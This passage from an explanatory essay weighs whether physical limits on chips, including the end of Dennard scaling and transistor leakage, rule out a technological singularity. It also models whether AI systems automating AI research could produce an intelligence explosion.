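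Modis correctly points out that Kurzweil judged his exponentials by how strongly they correlated with the data. This is a weak test, since any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly however much their slopes differ. On a stricter test, a logistic fits the history of American GDP about three times better than an exponential. That is good evidence that growth has slowed relative to an exponential, but much weaker evidence of where growth will stop.

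His forecasts have had mixed success. Using data up to 1988, he fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths that levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the actual share followed the curve until the mid-1990s. But he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years, with another wave of growth possible later. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

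Kurzweil answers the ceiling argument with his chain of S-curves. Modis replies that the chain follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, the individual curves last longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter towards both ends. He therefore treats shrinking product lifetimes as a sign of exhaustion, and calculates that a technology whose products last only 30 percent as long as they once did is 87 percent finished. He applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, and the next two versions lasted a little over half as long, so he concluded that Windows was 69 to 80 percent exhausted and would stop developing by the late 2020s, about when he expected Moore's Law to end. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. The method works only if the longest lifetime is already in the past,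 and nobody can know that until the technology is nearly finished.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law Revisited through Intel Chip Density*, found such a chain in transistor density itself. They fitted S-curves to Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and identified six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. This supports Modis's picture of growth in steps, but it also shows how easily his method could go wrong, because a few flat years don't show whether another wave is coming. Someone who fitted a single S-curve at the end of any wave but the last would have found a convincing ceiling, and the next wave would have broken through it.

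### Nordmann's objection to extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology as a whole has been accelerating. He does not estimate a hardware limit. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956, and the main change he identified in his own life was information technology. Two lifetimes are weak evidence, and readers of the essay replied with long lists of inventions he had left out. Still, he is right that faster computers do not by themselves mean faster progress in everything else.

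His argument about Moore's Law is stronger. He thinks its predictions were so accurate partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Companies can meet such a target only while doing so is affordable and physically possible. Engineers in the industry worried about whether nanotechnology could extend the trend, but he complains that believers in the singularity assumed it would, and then applied the same curve to biology and brain science.

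One of his examples is the direct link between a brain and a computer. People could send 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006, so enthusiasts expected the link to be as fast as speech by 2020. They had ignored the bottleneck, which was the exhausting concentration each bit required.

Nordmann shows that a trend needs a cause to continue, but not that the trend will stop. One reader objected that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the main question is whether there will be enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI. Another argued that reaching the limit of one technology generally triggers the growth of the next. Nordmann's criticism also applies to this argument, because without a specific successor technology it is just an extrapolation from past replacements.

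### Dettmers and the physical cost of computing

In the most recent version of the argument, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that the physical limits of computing will prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do whatever people can. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. He thinks people often discuss superintelligence as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical" (quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025).

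Dettmers's main physical concern is moving data, according to Turck's notes to a podcast with him, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). In an ordinary computer the processor and the memory are separate, so every number has to travel between them. Chip designers put small, fast memories called caches next to the processor. But a larger memory takes up more space, so its contents are further away on average and slower to reach. Beyond a certain point, extra arithmetic circuits sit idle because data can't reach them fast enough. Dettmers concludes that graphics processors (GPUs) will no longer improve meaningfully.

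He combines this with the claim that in AI, "If you want to get linear improvements, you need exponential resources," as quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a developer with a fixed budget can take one step every 6.6 years while the price-performance of chips doubles every two years. Once chips stop improving, the budget has to grow tenfold for every step, so a project that costs $1 billion would cost $1 trillion three steps later.

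According to another commenter in the same discussion, Dettmers also thinks AGI must be able to do physical work, and he expects robots to gather experience too slowly. He thinks a self-improving AI would face the same problem, because its improvements would also need more computing.

The most direct reply came a week later from Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI. He accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and finished models often use less than 10 percent when they run. Fu expects better software, chips designed together with that software, and training with four-bit numbers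 to bring roughly another tenfold gain. He adds that current models are a poor guide to what current hardware can do, since developers trained them on older chips and in smaller clusters.

The gain from using chips more fully can happen only once. Raising utilisation from 20 percent to 100 percent would multiply useful computing by five, or 2.3 doublings, which is less than five years of Moore's Law. Some of the waste may also come from the bottleneck Dettmers describes, because a circuit waiting for data counts as unused. If each step towards AGI takes ten times as much computing, Fu's order of magnitude is enough for one step. The main disagreement is whether AGI is one step away or five, which can't be determined from the utilisation figures or the physics of memory.

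Dettmers's critics can better answer the "not" in his title by pointing to the brain. In comments posted under the name tim_dettmers when he was a doctoral student, he argued that the brain, on about 20 watts, packs many orders of magnitude more computation into its volume than any classical computer ever will. He wrote that silicon that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. But the brain also shows that physics permits a 20-watt object with general intelligence. The limit he describes applies to today's chips, and a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

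One reader of Dettmers's essay asked why it ignored memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Memristors can store a number and calculate with it in the same place, which would avoid much of the data transfer between processor and memory. The reader says they promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient but gives no evidence that they are close to replacing GPUs. Memristors make it hard to argue that hardware limits will always rule out a singularity, but they don't refute the premise that no successor to GPUs is ready.

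Dettmers's later writing weakens the fourth premise. In *dlab Open Source Week*, a post announcing software from his laboratory, Dettmers (2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have cut some research work from a year to weeks or even days. He expects university laboratories to produce the most exciting research of the next decade because their resources are limited. This does not contradict his essay, since a tool can be very useful without being an AGI. But if people with few GPUs can make that much progress, AI progress depends on more than computing power.

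### How high the ceiling has to be

The first premise rules out infinite growth. Even Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an analysis of intelligence explosions, calls it implausible that progress would go to infinity, as it does in simple models. It predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will each reach a plateau, so hyperbolic growth can describe only part of the path. However, the definitions from Ulam, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil require only machines or a pace of change far beyond what people can follow, not infinite growth. Physical limits would therefore rule out a singularity only if they were too low to allow that.

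According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, Moore's law has already stalled by some measures and will soon reach fundamental limits by others. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that GPU performance will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, assuming that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom.

The next table compares that ceiling with three estimates of the computation needed to match a brain. The last column uses a separate assumption, in the spirit of Modis, that price-performance stops improving at ten times its 2020 value of 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

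| FLOP/s needed | Basis | GPUs at Epoch AI's ceiling | Cost at ten times 2020 price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 1 to 10 | $10,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 20 to 200 | $200,000 |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers's minimum | 1 million to 10 million | $10 billion |

On the first two estimates, even a low ceiling leaves enough hardware for a machine that matches a person, and for a great many copies of it. On Dettmers's, the same ceiling leaves a $10 billion machine that does the work of one employee, which nobody would buy. The clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs that Fu has in mind would reach 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s at Epoch AI's ceiling. By Carlsmith's estimate that equals at least 10,000 brains, and by Dettmers's it is at most a tenth of one. **The disagreement about whether hardware limits rule out superhuman machines is therefore mostly a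 disagreement about the brain, and only secondarily about the transistor.**

The table makes the hardware look somewhat better than it is, because it covers running a system but not training it, and leaves out the electricity and the cost of connecting the chips. But it also makes the hardware look worse by assuming that nothing replaces the GPU and that only brain-like software works.

### What a ceiling does to a date

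The argument is at its strongest against dates that come from extending a hardware trend alone. On a logistic, the date at which a quantity reaches a threshold T is

**date = t₀ + (1/α) · ln(T / (M − T))**

The logistic curve stays close to the exponential far below the ceiling but falls behind it near the ceiling. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential reaches 500 after 17.9 years and the logistic after 19.9. They reach 900 after 19.6 and 26.3 years, and 990 after 19.9 and 33.2 years. The logistic never reaches 1,000. Anyone who reads a date off a straight line on a semi-log chart is therefore assuming that the ceiling is far above the threshold, and the past data on the chart cannot confirm that.

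This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, which assumes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If price-performance stopped at 10¹⁴, it would be a trillion times too low, or about 40 doublings short. The problem is much smaller for human-level AI, because the necessary hardware already exists according to most of the estimates of the brain's computing power.

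The critics cannot use the same formula to prove that the threshold is out of reach, since they don't know M either, and a successor to the transistor would raise M. Better software lowers T by reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, and it can keep doing so for some time after chips stop improving.

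## The view that a singularity depends on machines improving machines

Kurzweil and his critics disagree about how long computing will keep improving, but both base their predictions on past trends. A third group of writers thinks the trend matters less than who does the research behind it. Until recently, people did all of that research, and a chip designer in 2020 thought no faster than one in 1965. If machines take over the research, each improvement in the machines speeds up the search for the next one, and the old doubling time is no longer a guide to future progress.

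### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's series

Good thought that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that this does not follow. Ideas may become harder to find, or the machines may have to wait for something they cannot supply themselves. Machines can even keep improving forever while the total improvement stays small. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor builds one that is 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the original.

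Good gave no rate of improvement. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits the missing step to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, and takes its best-known wording from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because engineers put in two years of work. Now replace the engineers with AI systems that are just as good and that run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes two years, as before. The AI systems then think twice as fast and finish the next two years of work in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three:

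**2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years**

The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes.

Hutter remarks that if this is right, Moore's Law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks machine intelligence could shorten the doubling time to months or even weeks. These two jumps in growth are not much to extrapolate from, but they suggest that a doubling time can hold for centuries and then change when the source of growth changes.

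The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its first thorough treatment in a philosophy journal in 2010. According to Hutter, Chalmers divided the possible obstacles into structural ones, such as diminishing returns or a lack of room above human intelligence, and ones that would prevent an otherwise possible intelligence explosion, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. Both men thought a lack of inclination to proceed was the most likely of these to prevent a singularity, though Hutter did not think it very likely to do so.

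The series leaves out diminishing returns. It assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work, but chip makers have had to keep adding researchers to maintain their pace. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the machines' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every step would last two years. If each took 50 percent more work, the steps would last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years instead of four. An explosion therefore requires the researchers' speed to grow faster than the work each doubling takes.

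### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers all these cases. Let x be the power of the machines that do the research, and suppose that

**dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)**

The growth rate, dx/dt divided by x, is k·x^e, where k sets the initial pace and e measures the feedback. (Here e is a parameter, not the base of natural logarithms.)

If e = 0, the growth rate is the constant k, and the solution is the exponential x = x₀·exp(kt). If e is negative, growth slows down as x rises. If e is positive, growth speeds up as x rises, and dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

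x(t) = (x₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

**t = x₀^(−e) / (e·k)**

At that date x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960.

Yudkowsky's series is close to the case e = 1. If speed doubles every two years of work, it grows at a rate of ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, per year of work. Machines of speed x do x years of work in each calendar year, so dx/dt = 0.35·x². Starting from x₀ = 1, x becomes infinite after 2.9 years. This is sooner than the four years in Yudkowsky's series because each small gain speeds up the work immediately, rather than only after a full doubling.

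The table keeps the same starting point and initial pace and varies only the feedback.

| e | x after ten years | When x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.5 | Never |
| 0 | 32 | Never |
| 0.01 | 34 | Year 289 |
| 0.1 | 70 | Year 29 |
| 0.5 | Already infinite | Year 5.8 |
| 1 | Already infinite | Year 2.9 |

After ten years, the curve for e = 0.01 is only 6 percent above the exponential, a gap that few measurements of computing power could detect. Yet only the curve for e = 0.01 has a singularity. A long record of apparently exponential growth therefore can't rule out weak feedback. It also gives no evidence about feedback that has not started yet, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Halving e doubles the time until the singularity.

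No real quantity follows the hyperbola to infinity, because k and e do not stay constant. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite computation in finite time. But he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a planet converted into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a true singularity.

Delays can stop the process much earlier. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) finds that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. For example, adding a fixed delay of three months to every step of Yudkowsky's series makes the steps 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5 years and so on, and they never fall below three months. Ten doublings then take six and a half years instead of four, and growth after that is nearly exponential,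 at almost four doublings a year. Improvement of about sixteenfold a year would probably still count as a singularity in Vinge's sense, though not in the mathematical sense.

### Faster machines and cleverer machines

Yudkowsky's series concerns speed. Hutter distinguishes such a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. He imagines a society of simulated people whose computer keeps getting faster. If their whole simulated world speeds up with them, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see them do more each year until nobody can follow, though none of the simulated people need have become more intelligent.

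Intelligence, unlike speed, may also have an upper limit. Noughts and crosses, for example, has a perfect strategy that no amount of computing can improve. Hutter uses a formal measure that scores a system between 0 and 1 by its average performance over all computable problems, with simpler problems counting for more. On that scale there is a best possible system. He also shows that a change of scale can easily create a singularity. If a chess program's score I climbs steadily to a maximum of 1, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at the same moment. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the rescaled score by ten, although the program has barely improved. An infinity on a graph of intelligence may therefore come from the choice of units, which is less likely when progress is measured in years of research work.

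Speed may be enough to meet most definitions of the singularity. A laboratory that did a century of research in a month would make the future very hard to predict, even if none of its researchers was more gifted than a good human scientist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly argues that existing human abilities, run at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond anything people achieve. The paper considers a runaway loop in research plausible, but its safety plan assumes that AI abilities will not jump when computing and research effort rise gradually. These positions are compatible because computing and research effort could themselves start to rise very fast.

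### Software, chips and factories

AI systems can speed up the development of their successors in at least three ways, only one of which involves improving transistors. The delays below are rough estimates.

| What AI improves | How the gain feeds back | Delay | Does it need better chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The same chips do more research | Weeks to months, for a new training run | No |
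| Chip technology | Each new chip does more research | A year or more for a design, longer for a new manufacturing process | Yes |
| Chip production | More chips do research | Several years for a new factory | No |

Yudkowsky wrote about computing speed, so his series belongs in the second row, where the delays are a serious problem. Its fourth step lasts three months, about as long as a wafer spends in an advanced factory. Without a much faster way to make chips, the hardware loop would lose most of its acceleration after a few doublings.

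The software loop has no such step. A better training method can go into the next training run, and some improvements can go straight into a model already in use. Most recent work on the subject therefore starts with this loop, which could keep running even if Moore's Law stalled.

Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops like this to be slower than the software loop. In their model, however, the strengths of the loops add up, so the others could help sustain a software loop that is too weak on its own.

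### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Economists have expressed the balance between faster research and harder problems as a number that one can try to measure. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, asked how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into software doubles. This number is usually called r. Efficiency has doubled when software reaches the same ability with half the computing.

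If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the amount of AI labour. When r is above 1, doubling total research more than doubles software efficiency, and therefore the labour available for the next round, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, growth slows over time. In the simplest version of the model, the feedback exponent from the earlier equation is e = 1 − 1/r.

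Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff numbers and computing for experiments at leading AI companies have both roughly tripled annually. They also assume that efficiency has tripled each year, which gives r = 1. They list several other estimates of software progress, and the next table applies the same calculation to them. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from text.

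| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All training methods, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All training methods, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. They vary partly because small and large models really differ, and partly because developers no longer publish how much computing they use.

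GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper dated 28 September 2026, gives a more optimistic range. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to a Chinese press account by Dong Jing (董静), *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper estimates r at about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI systems did all the research and such returns lasted, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

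Where r falls between 1.2 and 1.9 greatly affects how much software must improve to speed up progress. In the simple model, the pace of progress is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power e. To make progress ten times as fast as it was just after full automation, software must become 10^(1/e) times as efficient. That is about 130-fold at r = 1.9 and a million-fold at r = 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. On that record, another 130-fold gain seems quite achievable, but software could easily reach its limit before a million-fold gain on the same chips.

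### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The calculation so far assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and many critics expect this need to stop the software loop. Hutter already thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms.

AI research uses a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly become part of a product. According to GovAI's summary, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models. But with the same number of chips, a thousand times as many researchers would each have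 a thousandth as much computing for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, the extra researchers add nothing. If instead 1 percent more labour always adds a third of a percent to research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort tenfold, which would still be a dramatic change. Economic theory would suggest that ratio if labour makes up a third of the budget, which is roughly the share of researchers' pay in one estimate of the cost of training a model. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used company data to try to measure how far labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

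Defenders of the software loop reply that efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a test model takes half the computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Better researchers may also waste fewer tests. The Decoder describes an attempt by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to measure the human work that goes into a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, the contestants made training 33 times faster. Each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours, and two of the most active contestants said in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Anyone who could tell in advance which ideas would fail could save much of that time and computing.

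The reply is weaker if new methods help only in large models, because small experiments then can't reveal or benefit from them. Software has improved faster at large scale than at small scale, which is some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with C = min(A, T)·T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise C until A reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. Further improvements in the algorithms then have no effect unless T increases.

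Moore's Law matters to this argument if experiments or large training runs limit AI research. The software loop can then go no faster than the supply of computing allows, and that supply depends on better chips and more factories. If thought can largely replace experiments, the loop could keep accelerating on existing chips.

### How far AI had sped up AI research by October 2026

AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used AI agents that wrote and edited entire files. Dong reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, according to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its AI research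 and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. A month later OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

Spending has risen just as steeply. The median OpenAI researcher went from spending almost nothing on AI agents in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

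These figures show how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's time, a machine that writes all of it instantly speeds the researcher up by only a third. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts at a workshop it held in 2025 saw such evidence as a step towards full automation, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

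Direct evidence on speed is thinner, and most of it comes from the people who use the tools. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about four times, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. There is also some evidence that the models' judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

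The results were more modest when METR had six AI models continue from an already highly optimised record in the training contest. Each could spend up to $10,000 on computing, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but someone else has to pick the rest. A burst of easy gains in one part of AI research can look like the start of a runaway loop and then stop.

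Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence in a rough calculation. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of software raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which works out at roughly 15 percent more effort per point. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If its researchers really became four times as productive over that time, each point added 9 percent. **By this estimate, AI was speeding up AI research, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.**

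Feedback below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9 percent per point, every gain from human research brings a further 56 percent through the loop, then 56 percent of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. The result also depends heavily on r. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent per point, so the loop would already sustain itself. But a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, amounts to only 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point is probably rising, since early language models were of almost no use to researchers.

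*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number for how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. The speed of progress alone won't show when this number passes 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 if it comes from other sources, such as more chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

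The paper by Hinton and his co-authors sounds more alarming than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but both can be right because they consider different situations. Cunningham's group estimates the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, whereas Hinton's group asks what would happen if machines did all of it. Hinton's group argues that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, though they do not treat this as settled. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 October, lists what they say could slow or prevent an explosion: limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns.

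Full automation had not happened by then. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Even that would not guarantee an explosion, since the outcome would still depend on r and on the supply of computing for experiments. Outsiders can't estimate either well, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents.

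## How close transistors are to their physical limits

If AI research needs more and more computing for its experiments, even an intelligence explosion depends on how much better chips can become. Transistors run into several problems as they shrink, at different sizes and for different reasons, rather than the single hard stop that the argument from the size of atoms suggests. Engineers have already found ways around some of these problems. Heat has held chips back most since the mid-2000s, and it has little to do with the size of atoms.

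### Source, drain, channel and gate

Current enters a transistor at the source, crosses a short stretch of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the drain. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a conductor called the gate. While the transistor is off, the channel forms an energy barrier that few electrons from the source can cross. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the insulator and lowers the barrier, so current flows. Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which pairs these transistors with ones that work the opposite way, switching on when the gate voltage is low.

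The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the channel opens. The supply voltage, which the chip uses to switch transistors on, has to be well above the threshold if they are to switch quickly. Gate, insulator and channel together form a capacitor, a device that stores charge, and every switch fills or empties it. The power that a chip spends on switching is

**P = α·f·C·V²**

where C is the total capacitance of its transistors and wires, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. Because the voltage enters as a square, lowering it is the most effective way to save power.

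### Dennard's rules for shrinking

In 1970, IBM formed a small research group to exploit expected advances in printing fine patterns on silicon, according to one of its members (Dennard, 1981). The group's 1974 paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), described transistors with dimensions of about one micrometre and gave rules for making them smaller. The central rule is to divide every length and voltage by the same factor. Because an electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, the field inside the transistor stays the same, and electrons behave much as they did in the larger version.

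A factor of 1.4 is convenient because 1.4 squared is about 2. The table shows the effects of one such step, and of shrinking the dimensions without lowering the voltage.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | Halves | Halves |
| Supply voltage | Falls 1.4-fold | Unchanged |
| Electric field | Unchanged | Rises 1.4-fold |
| Capacitance of a transistor | Falls 1.4-fold | Falls 1.4-fold |
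| Switching delay | Falls 1.4-fold | Halves |
| Energy per switch | Falls 2.7-fold | Falls 1.4-fold |
| Power per unit of area, at full speed | Unchanged | Rises 2.7-fold |

The middle column follows from arithmetic. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by a factor of 2/1.4, or about 1.4. The energy per switch is proportional to CV², so it falls by a factor of 1.4 cubed, or about 2.7. Each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the total power is unchanged. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes the result as faster, cheaper gates that also use less energy, and adds that the industry never followed the rules completely.

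For the first decade, the industry hardly followed Dennard's scaling rules. Slides by Horowitz show that supply voltages were not falling before the mid-1980s, while power was rising. Many chips then used circuits that drew current even when not switching. Manufacturers moved to CMOS, which draws very little current between switches, and then began to lower the voltage. Dennard scaling in the full sense therefore lasted about two decades.

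### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor below its threshold voltage still lets some current through. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the energy barrier into the channel. Their number falls exponentially with the barrier's height E, as e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is the Boltzmann constant. Cutting the current tenfold means raising the barrier by kT·ln 10, or about 0.06 electronvolts at room temperature. Even a gate with perfect control of the channel needs about 60 millivolts (mV) to raise the barrier by that amount.

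Real gates share control with the silicon underneath. Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, a review of possible replacements for silicon, give the full expression as

**S = ln(10) · (kT/q) · (1 + C_dep/C_ox)**

Here S is the gate voltage needed for a tenfold change in current, q is the charge of an electron, C_ox is the capacitance between the gate and the channel, and C_dep is the capacitance between the channel and the silicon below. The last bracketed term can approach 1 but never fall below it. The best silicon transistors in the comparison reach 65 to 70 mV, so engineers have almost exhausted the improvement available from reducing this term.

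The formula does not depend on the transistor's size. With a threshold of 600 mV, an ideal transistor that is fully off passes a ten-billionth of the current it passes at the threshold. Halving the threshold raises that fraction to one in 100,000. **Each 100 mV reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46.** While thresholds were high, leakage was so small that chip designers could accept a hundredfold increase. By the mid-2000s they could no longer accept such increases, so they stopped lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage had to stay above it.

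If the voltage had kept following Dennard's rule, ten more generations would have lowered it from 1 volt to about 35 mV. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put it at around 0.7 volts today. They cite a theoretical minimum of 36 mV for a working switch, but consider it unrealistic for complex circuits. At that voltage, an open transistor would carry only about four times as much current as a closed one. Other work they cite finds that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits switch so slowly that leakage during each operation wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. A more cautious estimate of the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy per switch, and lowering it to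 0.2 would cut it twelvefold.

Sources disagree about how much power leakage now consumes. Bharadwaj and colleagues write that it dominates the heat a chip produces. Ho and colleagues report that forecasters in the early 2000s expected this to happen by the end of that decade, but a 2014 measurement attributed less than 2 percent of a processor's energy to leakage. The measurement is better evidence than the general statement. Older flat transistors leaked about 10 nanoamperes each, so a chip with 80 billion of them would lose 520 watts at 0.65 volts. For transistors with the channel in a raised fin, which the gate surrounds on three sides, the same calculation gives a hundredth of a watt. But designers also kept leakage small by not lowering the voltage, so leakage now adds to energy use mostly by keeping switching energy higher.

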